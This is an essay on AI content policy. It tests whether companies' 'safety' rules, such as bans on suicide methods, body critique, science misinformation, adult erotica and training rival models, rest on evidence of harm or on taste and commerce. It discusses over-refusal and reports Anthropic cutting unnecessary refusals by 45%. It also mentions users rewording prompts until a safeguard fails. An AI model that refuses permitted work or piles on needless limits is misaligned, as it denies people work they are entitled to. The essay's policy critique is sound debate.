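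This test is easy to pass dishonestly, because almost any private belief can be restated in public terms. Someone who finds romance with a chatbot degrading can say that it "undermines social connection", and the words "health" and "safety" are especially well suited to this. The campaigners Harcourt describes did much the same when they stopped talking about sin.

One way to check whether a restriction rests on disapproval rather than harm is to apply the stated reason to something the company likes. If the company restricts betting because people may lose more money than they can afford, the same reason applies to buying speculative shares and opening a restaurant. The company may have a good answer, perhaps that betting is more addictive. If it doesn't, the restriction probably rests partly on disapproval of gambling.

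The test requires a reason for the rule that even a person who doesn't mind gambling would count as a reason. It shouldn't require everyone to accept the rule itself, because then no rule would pass. A betting enthusiast can agree that paying the rent matters but think the company has exaggerated the danger, and evidence might settle that disagreement because it is about facts.

### An honest label

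A company may have legitimate reasons for a rule that have nothing to do with danger. The betting rule might exist because some states require a licence for betting advice, because an app store won't carry gambling products, or because the founders dislike gambling. A company that makes a chatbot for primary schools can refuse to write erotica without showing that it would hurt anyone.

When a company files a rule made for reasons of law, commerce or taste under "safety", users assume there is evidence of harm. Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, argues that talk of harm lets advocates gain an "illicit rhetorical advantage", and would retire the harm principle altogether. A milder remedy is to label each rule by its actual reason, with each label carrying its own obligation. A safety rule would have to pass the tests on harm and evidence. For a legal rule, the company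 would cite the law and apply the rule only where that law applies. For a rule based on commerce or taste, the company would only have to say so.

In October 2025, OpenAI said it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that critics ranged from the billionaire Mark Cuban to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to R-rated films, with protection for younger users and more leeway for adults. This came close to changing the label on erotica, because he was in effect treating it as a matter of taste for adults while keeping safety as the reason for restricting it for minors.

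Companies choose their own labels and may choose flattering ones, but outsiders can check a label against what the rule covers. A rule based on danger should apply wherever the danger is. If the betting rule exempts a bookmaker that pays for its odds to appear in the chatbot's answers, "commerce" would be a more accurate label. Mixed motives are common, and a company that doesn't know which of its reasons came first can give two labels.

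### A fresh justification and a review date

If the company later extends its rule from cash bets to fantasy football, it should have to identify who the game harms and give new evidence of that harm. Evidence that fast, repeated betting is addictive doesn't automatically apply to a season-long game among colleagues.

Kaye similarly wanted companies to set criteria for when a change needs a human rights assessment, to include revisions of content rules among those changes, and to keep assessing as circumstances change. He complained that they too often changed their rules without evaluating the effect in real cases. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its model specification as an evolving document with a process for modifying individual elements. That process lets OpenAI narrow a rule as easily as widen it, but the ability to revisit a rule doesn't oblige OpenAI to do so.

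Companies can reasonably object that they can't write a detailed justification for every edit while attackers change their methods every week. The burden would be manageable if edits that only clarify a rule needed no new justification, and if a company could widen a rule first in an emergency and justify the change within, say, 90 days.

Reviews can also become a formality. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 permanent and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. A company reviewing its own rules faces no opposition party or public vote, so it would probably be even more inclined to renew them.

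The expiry date therefore matters less than what the company writes down when it adopts the rule. It could commit to dropping the fantasy football clause if, after a year, reviewers find that more than nine in ten blocked conversations were harmless. People would notice if it then renewed the clause anyway.

### Appeals and a say for outsiders

Kaye found that social media companies' appeals were often so limited or slow that users effectively had no remedy. He added that restoring a deleted post may not be enough if the deletion has already lost its author money or damaged their reputation. AI companies handle far too many requests for a person to reconsider every refusal. They could offer a human appeal when they close an account or report a user, and have independent reviewers examine a random sample of ordinary refusals. Independence would probably help people accept the results. In Anthropic's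 survey, 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to decide how AI is developed and used, and only 15% trusted AI companies.

An appeal only helps a user who thinks the company misapplied a rule. Outsiders who think the rule itself is wrong need some influence over the rules. In the best-documented attempt to give them that influence, Huang and colleagues at the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had written.

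The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on each other's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

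The researchers didn't simply choose the most popular statements. Polis sorted voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with each statement. They then multiplied the shares to get a score called *group-aware consensus*:

consensus = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

Suppose group A has 80% of the participants and group B has 20%. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74. If 98% of group A but only 38% of group B agrees with another statement, its score is about 0.37, even though its overall support is also 86%. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would have become a principle.

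Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their *constitution*, the written principles that guide a model's training. One used the public's principles and the other Anthropic's. The two sets overlapped by about half. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
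|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Grade-school maths test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine dimensions | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |
| Asked whether the moon landing was faked | Explained why scientists think it was real | Refused to answer |

The experiment shows that public input is practical and needn't make a model worse. It is less helpful about disputed harm categories, because the consensus score is designed to discard statements that divide people. The researchers also decided which statements were in scope, and they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. Companies have since built systems that can alert parents or the police, and public input would now be especially valuable on whether to use them.

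OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) dealt more directly with disagreement. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to sensitive prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's model specification, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The differences mainly involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

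OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company declined to allow more tailored political content, citing the risk of large-scale targeting, and deferred a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults. It had a fair argument, since participants judged single answers and didn't have to think about children's safety or mass persuasion. But participants were only consulted, because OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the results and decided which of them to follow.

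In a follow-up study, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that participants had rated or written for 986 of the prompts. Many of these criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for instance, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary and another was to include the Islamic context. A company could look for such conflicts before adding a category. If informed people remain divided about what a good answer would be, the category probably contains a contested value judgment.

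Public input can also cause problems when it works as intended. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that principles chosen by most participants govern the model even when people who rejected those principles are using it. Group-aware consensus reduces this problem within the sample, but not for people in other countries. Organized campaigns might also try to capture the process. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, report that their proposed process could withstand 50% bad actors among participating citizens, provided that 75% of the deliberating body has good intentions. They tested this on simulated people, so the result offers some reassurance about the design but much less about how a real campaign would behave.

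### Does Anthropic's harm framework tell the company when to stop?

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) lists five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic and societal impacts, and impacts on individual autonomy. For each, the company considers likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, the technology's contribution, and how feasible it is to reduce the harm.

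These factors are sensible, and some could count against a new category. For example, the technology contributes almost nothing if a betting tip is on the front page of every newspaper. But the five dimensions cover almost everything people complain about, including the psychological impact of a joke that embarrasses someone and the economic impact of a bad restaurant recommendation.

| Test | What the framework includes | What it lacks |
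|---|---|---|
| Named harm and victim | Five dimensions; affected populations | A duty to name either one in the published rule |
| Evidence | Likelihood, causality, the technology's contribution | A threshold |
| Clear, legitimate and proportionate | A commitment to "proportionate safeguards" | A duty to try the mildest measure first |
| Reasons others could accept | Nothing specific | A way to identify disputes about values |
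| Honest label | Nothing specific | A separate place for commercial reasons |
| Fresh justification | A commitment to adapt the framework | Review dates; a way to remove a category |
| Appeal and outside say | An invitation to researchers, policy experts and industry | An appeal; a role for ordinary users |

The framework gives no criterion for when Anthropic should stop adding harms. It describes the dimensions as having "room to grow and expand over time" and doesn't mention that they might shrink. The closest thing to a limit is autonomy, because a needless refusal also restricts what a person can do. But Anthropic lists autonomy as something AI may damage, so it could just as easily support a new category, such as one for over-reliance on a chatbot's advice.

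Anthropic recognizes that refusals have downsides. It reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals after the company weighed the downsides of refusing against those of answering. It has also narrowed some of its written rules, including the one on beauty standards. So the company can stop expanding a category and even narrow it, but the framework doesn't explain how it decides to do so. Adding a threshold and a review date for each category would be a modest change, and would let outsiders see whether the factors ever lead Anthropic to reject a proposed harm.

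### Who decides which risk is acceptable?

A deeper objection to all seven tests is that every safety rule already contains a value judgment, so a test for keeping value judgments out of "safety" looks hopeless. In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), the American scientist William Lowrance defined a thing as safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. Scientists can measure a risk, but whether to accept it depends on what people care about. Fearnley and Habli, whose baseline comes from safety engineering, also acknowledge that decisions about acceptable risk "entail value judgements".

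The evidence test has the same problem, since somebody has to choose the values of *H* and *C*. Suppose that each year the betting rule prevents 10 serious harms, such as evictions, and blocks 100,000 harmless conversations, or 10,000 for each harm prevented. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether that is obviously worthwhile or absurd.

Lowrance was right, but some rules are still more defensible than others. If a narrower rule prevents the same 10 evictions and blocks only 20,000 harmless conversations, both people should prefer it, whatever value they put on a conversation. Both should also reject a rule that prevents no evictions. People can find defects like these in many bad rules without agreeing on values.

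Companies can also be inconsistent. If the same company rejects another rule that would disrupt only 500 harmless conversations for each equally serious harm prevented, it has to explain why evictions caused by gambling matter so much more. It may have a good reason, but it probably won't look for one until somebody compares the two numbers.

An AI company can at least publish the value judgment that remains. The US Department of Transportation publishes the dollar value it assigns to preventing one death when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. That value has been more than $13 million in recent years. People object to the figure, and some object to having one, but they can see it and argue for a different one. An AI company's users can't see how much legitimate use its thresholds give up to prevent a given amount of harm.

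Some rules don't require agreement on a single rate. When the adult at risk is also the one who would lose the conversation, the company can let her choose, unless one of Mill's exceptions applies. For example, a gambler could turn on a setting that makes the chatbot refuse to discuss betting, while others leave it off. This setting doesn't protect children whose father leaves it off and gambles away the rent, so the company still has to decide how many harmless conversations to block for their sake.

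## The tests applied to six disputed rules

The table shows how six disputed rules fare as *safety* rules, so a rule that fails may still be reasonable for another reason. It omits the last two tests because their results barely differ across the six rules. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy sets a review date for any rule, and OpenAI offers appeals only for mistakes in enforcement.

| Rule | Harm and victim | Evidence | Clear and proportionate | Reason others could accept | Honest label | Verdict |
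|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing suicide methods (both companies) | Yes | Strong | Yes, for refusals | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Banning the shaming, ranking or critiquing of bodies by size or shape (Anthropic) | Sometimes | Weak for most adults | No | Yes | Yes | Needs narrowing |
| Banning false or misleading statements on science (Anthropic) | Sometimes | Strong for some health claims | No | Yes | Yes | Needs narrowing |
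| Steering emotionally attached adults towards other people (OpenAI) | Disputed | Weak | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Depends on the reader |
| Refusing sexual content for adults (Anthropic) | No | Weak | No | Partly | No | Fails |
| Banning the training of rival models on outputs (OpenAI) | Partly | Plausible | No | Yes | No | Fails |

### Suicide methods

Someone who asks for a suicide method may use it, so the harm and the victim are clear. Some of the best evidence that obstacles save lives comes from Britain, which replaced its poisonous household gas with a safer kind in the 1960s and 1970s. Between 1963 and 1975, annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 to 3,693, which suggests that many people who lost one method didn't turn to another. A chatbot's refusal is a weaker obstacle, because a determined user can often find the information elsewhere, but it also does very little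 to hinder legitimate work. A crime novelist can write a convincing death without usable instructions, and a nurse who needs to know when an overdose becomes dangerous is asking about treatment, which the rule needn't restrict.

Punishing the person who asks is another matter. Anthropic gives "soliciting methods" as an example of a prohibited use, so a suicidal user breaks the policy by asking and could lose the account. That fails the test of proportionality, since the refusal already withholds the method. One added sentence would fix it:

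> We will not suspend anyone's account for asking about suicide or self-harm.

The company would lose a way to stop a user who keeps rewording a question until a safeguard fails. It would have to rely on better refusals or on a person reading the conversation.

### Bodies

A girl whose classmates use a model to rank the bodies in their year is plainly a victim, but Anthropic's separate clause against shaming, humiliating or bullying individuals would already cover most such cases. The clause on bodies mainly adds cases in which nobody objects, such as a bodybuilder who wants a critique of his own physique. It also prohibits presenting weight as a measure of a person's "inherent worth or discipline". Measuring someone's worth by weight is cruel, but the prohibition could also cover a boxing coach who describes his sport by writing that making weight takes discipline.

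The clause fails on clarity because "harmful idealization" requires users to know in advance which ideals are harmful. It is also disproportionate for most adults, who can admire a body without becoming ill. A narrower rule would name the people at risk:

> Do not use our products to shame a person's body without their consent, or to encourage extreme thinness or rapid weight loss in minors or in anyone who shows signs of an eating disorder.

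This would remove some protection against material written for a general audience. A website could use Claude to write articles praising very thin models. Some of its readers would be 15 or already ill, but Claude would have no information about them. Anthropic's clause on eating disorders would still cover the worst of this material, including tips on purging.

### False statements on science

Read literally, Anthropic's ban on false or misleading information about "medical, health, or science issues" covers a teacher who tells a class that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, as well as most science fiction. Anthropic exempts disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its rule on impersonation but doesn't repeat the exemption in the clause on science. Anthropic presumably doesn't want to stop the teacher, so it must be relying on its staff and classifiers not to enforce much of the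 clause, which means users can't tell from the text what is forbidden in practice.

The evidence is strong only for a small part of what the clause covers, such as a leaflet that recommends bleach for autism. A rule for that part could read:

> Do not create or spread false claims that could lead someone to take something dangerous, or to refuse or abandon effective prevention or treatment.

The rule would still cover false claims that discourage vaccination. It would no longer cover a man who sincerely assures his neighbours that the local volcano can't erupt this year, even though they could die if they believed him. It also wouldn't cover honest mistakes about climate change, because the effects of those mistakes on policy are much harder to trace to a victim. A company that set up a fake research institute to spread the same false claims would still break Anthropic's rules on deceptive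 campaigns.

### Attached adults and two fair readers

OpenAI trains its models to encourage users who are attached to them to value human company too. Two fair readers could agree on everything about a widow who prefers ChatGPT to her bridge club and still disagree about this rule.

The first reader thinks friendship with other people is part of a good life, much as health is, and that someone can lose it without noticing that she is worse off. On this view, the widow has been harmed, and a gentle remark about friends is an easy way to reduce the harm. The second reader thinks an adult's life goes badly only if it does so by standards she would accept on reflection. The widow has thought about it and is content, so this reader sees no harm and concludes that the rule fails the first test. This reader sets *H* at zero in the threshold *p* × *H* > *C*, so no probability can justify the remark,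 however small *C* is.

The two readers disagree about whether losing human company harms an adult who doesn't miss it. Research could make this disagreement matter less, but it couldn't settle it. If a five-year study found that a third of people like the widow became seriously ill because of their attachment, both readers would support the rule. If the study found no illness, only the first reader would still want the rule.

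Both could accept a rule that depends on signs of ordinary harm:

> When an adult mentions lost sleep, neglected duties or a belief that the model loves them, the model should point this out and suggest someone who could help. Otherwise it should not comment on how much the user socializes.

This would miss people who hide the signs and people whose attachment is harmless now but will later make them ill. The first reader would also regret that it does nothing for the widow.

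### Sexual content for adults

A separate section of Anthropic's policy bans sexually explicit content for every user. It covers sex acts, content "related to sexual fetishes or fantasies", incest, bestiality and "erotic chats", and it doesn't specify a harm or a victim. Other sections already prohibit sexual material involving children and intimate images of people who haven't consented, so this one mostly adds a ban on fiction and fantasy among adults. A 50-year-old romance writer may not use Claude to draft an explicit love scene, and neither may her publisher, even if it sells only to adults.

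OpenAI has changed its reasons for restricting such material several times. In 2021 the reason was that its filters weren't reliable enough. By 2024 OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed a rule against "NSFW (not safe for work) content". Brown (2024) quotes the definition, which covered whatever "would not be appropriate in a conversation in a professional setting", such as erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. The standard is office manners, so it groups love scenes with swearing, whether or not either hurts anyone.

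In February 2025 OpenAI began to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts and called this a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Fortune (2025). In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists only sexual content involving minors as prohibited outright. That October, Sam Altman promised erotica for verified adults. OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December, postponed it to early 2026 and shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

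In September, the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to the Brazilian article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). OpenAI's usage policy of 20 November prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and exposing minors to sexual content, but it does not ban erotica for adults. OpenAI's rules for customers therefore allow content that ChatGPT was still restricting two months earlier.

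The most serious harm that a flat ban might prevent is the exposure of minors. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's system for guessing ages from behaviour got about 10% of users wrong in internal tests. That figure doesn't show how many of the errors were minors classed as adults. But if one in ten teenagers passed as an adult, a chatbot with 20 million teenage users would expose 2 million of them. In October 2026, Common Sense Media found that the protections in ChatGPT for Teens weren't working as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

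These failures are a good argument against relying on guesses about age, but a weaker one against a feature that stays off until an adult asks for it and proves their age with a document. Adults who didn't want to show a document would lose only the erotica. Companies can also write different rules for different age groups. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

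It is harder to tell whether erotic conversations make people dependent. OpenAI's advisers warned that they could create unhealthy attachments, and one feared that ChatGPT would become a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI decided to do long-term research first, partly because nobody has hard data on the effects, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). Research on pornography helps only a little. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) reviews this research and reports that studies have failed to establish that pornography causes sexually violent beliefs or behaviour. Some studies found benefits, though few researchers have looked for them. But a chatbot could well be worse than a film, because it replies and can remember the user's name. The worry is about a model that plays a user's lover, and it hardly applies to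 a writer who only wants a love scene for a novel.

Sexual images of real people have clear victims. xAI's chatbot Grok drew worldwide condemnation after people used it to fabricate such images, including images of children, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Mink and colleagues cite research that found suicide and post-traumatic stress among victims of this kind of abuse. They also report that developers can't yet block these images without also blocking other sexual images, or even ordinary images of people. Three of the 28 creators of AI sexual content they interviewed admitted making intimate images of real people without consent, although the researchers had recruited from communities that forbid it. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is, but it shows that a written rule won't stop everyone.

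A company that offers image generation therefore has a good reason to refuse all realistic sexual pictures. That reason doesn't extend to prose about invented characters, because prose has no face to recognize.

The law doesn't explain the flat ban either. Mink and colleagues point out that in the United States, AI-generated sexual content is protected speech unless it is obscene or non-consensual. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) goes further, arguing that the interests behind laws on non-consensual intimate images "do not readily translate to AI-generated sexual content", even when a picture shows a real person. That argument concerns what legislators may prohibit. A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her is hurt whatever the courts decide, and a company is free to forbid such pictures.

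Official pressure may still have had an effect. Mink and colleagues describe how the attorneys general of 48 states asked platforms and payment processors to help reduce non-consensual material. Some companies responded by closing marketplaces that traded in it, and others by restricting sexual content in general. OpenAI took the targeted approach in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, where it announced a new tool in November 2026 for detecting child sexual abuse material. The tool does not restrict romance writing.

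Concern for reputation probably explains this rule more than any of these harms does. Some of OpenAI's investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". OpenAI is also much more permissive with other legal but unpopular subjects. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts emphasizing the need to justify the business ethically as a violation. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, and the evidence that love scenes cause harm is much weaker.

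OpenAI has a more honest label available. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm to people as one goal and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as another, so OpenAI could assign its restriction on erotica to the second. Anthropic could do the same in two sentences:

> We do not offer sexually explicit content. This is a choice about our product, and we do not claim that such content is harmful.

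That would cost no protection at all, because the ban would stay the same. If Anthropic wanted a safety rule instead, it would need something narrower:

> Do not create sexual content that involves minors or sexualizes a real person without their consent. Do not create realistic sexual images of anyone, or provide sexual content to people who have not proved that they are adults. Do not build products in which a model acts as a user's sexual partner.

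This would address most of the concern about minors and nearly all of that about images. It would also prevent the kind of attachment that OpenAI's advisers feared, at least until someone has done the research. It would not stop a teenager who used a parent's verified account or an adult who became dependent on reading stories. Filters would also make more mistakes than they would under a flat ban. When OpenAI's engineers used training data that included sexual content, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Anthropic might reasonably decide that a love scene isn't worth the engineering, but that is also a commercial reason.

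### Training rival models

OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to train rivals is the hardest case, because its factual premise is probably right and the harm could be enormous. If a copied model without safeguards could help someone start an epidemic, *H* is so large that even a tiny *p* justifies a burdensome rule, and the company needs little evidence to pass the evidence test. But a large *H* is an equally good reason to stop a dangerous model that doesn't compete with OpenAI. The ban may allow that model while blocking a careful competitor, so it fails the proportionality and label tests.

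A rule aimed at the danger would apply to both:

> Do not use our outputs to train a model for release unless its developer has tested it for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and published safeguards that match the results.

This would be harder to enforce because OpenAI usually couldn't check a developer's tests, and a careless company could publish flattering ones. The present rule excludes competitors without requiring OpenAI to judge their safeguards. Requiring an outside evaluator would help, but small developers might not be able to afford one.

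OpenAI could also keep its ban on competitors as a term of business, which is how it presented the ban in 2023. Anthropic already lists its own version under abuse of its platform, and would only have to limit it to *competing* models. OpenAI would lose no protection with both rules in place. It would still refuse a competitor with excellent safeguards, and would give as its reason that it doesn't want to help a competitor.
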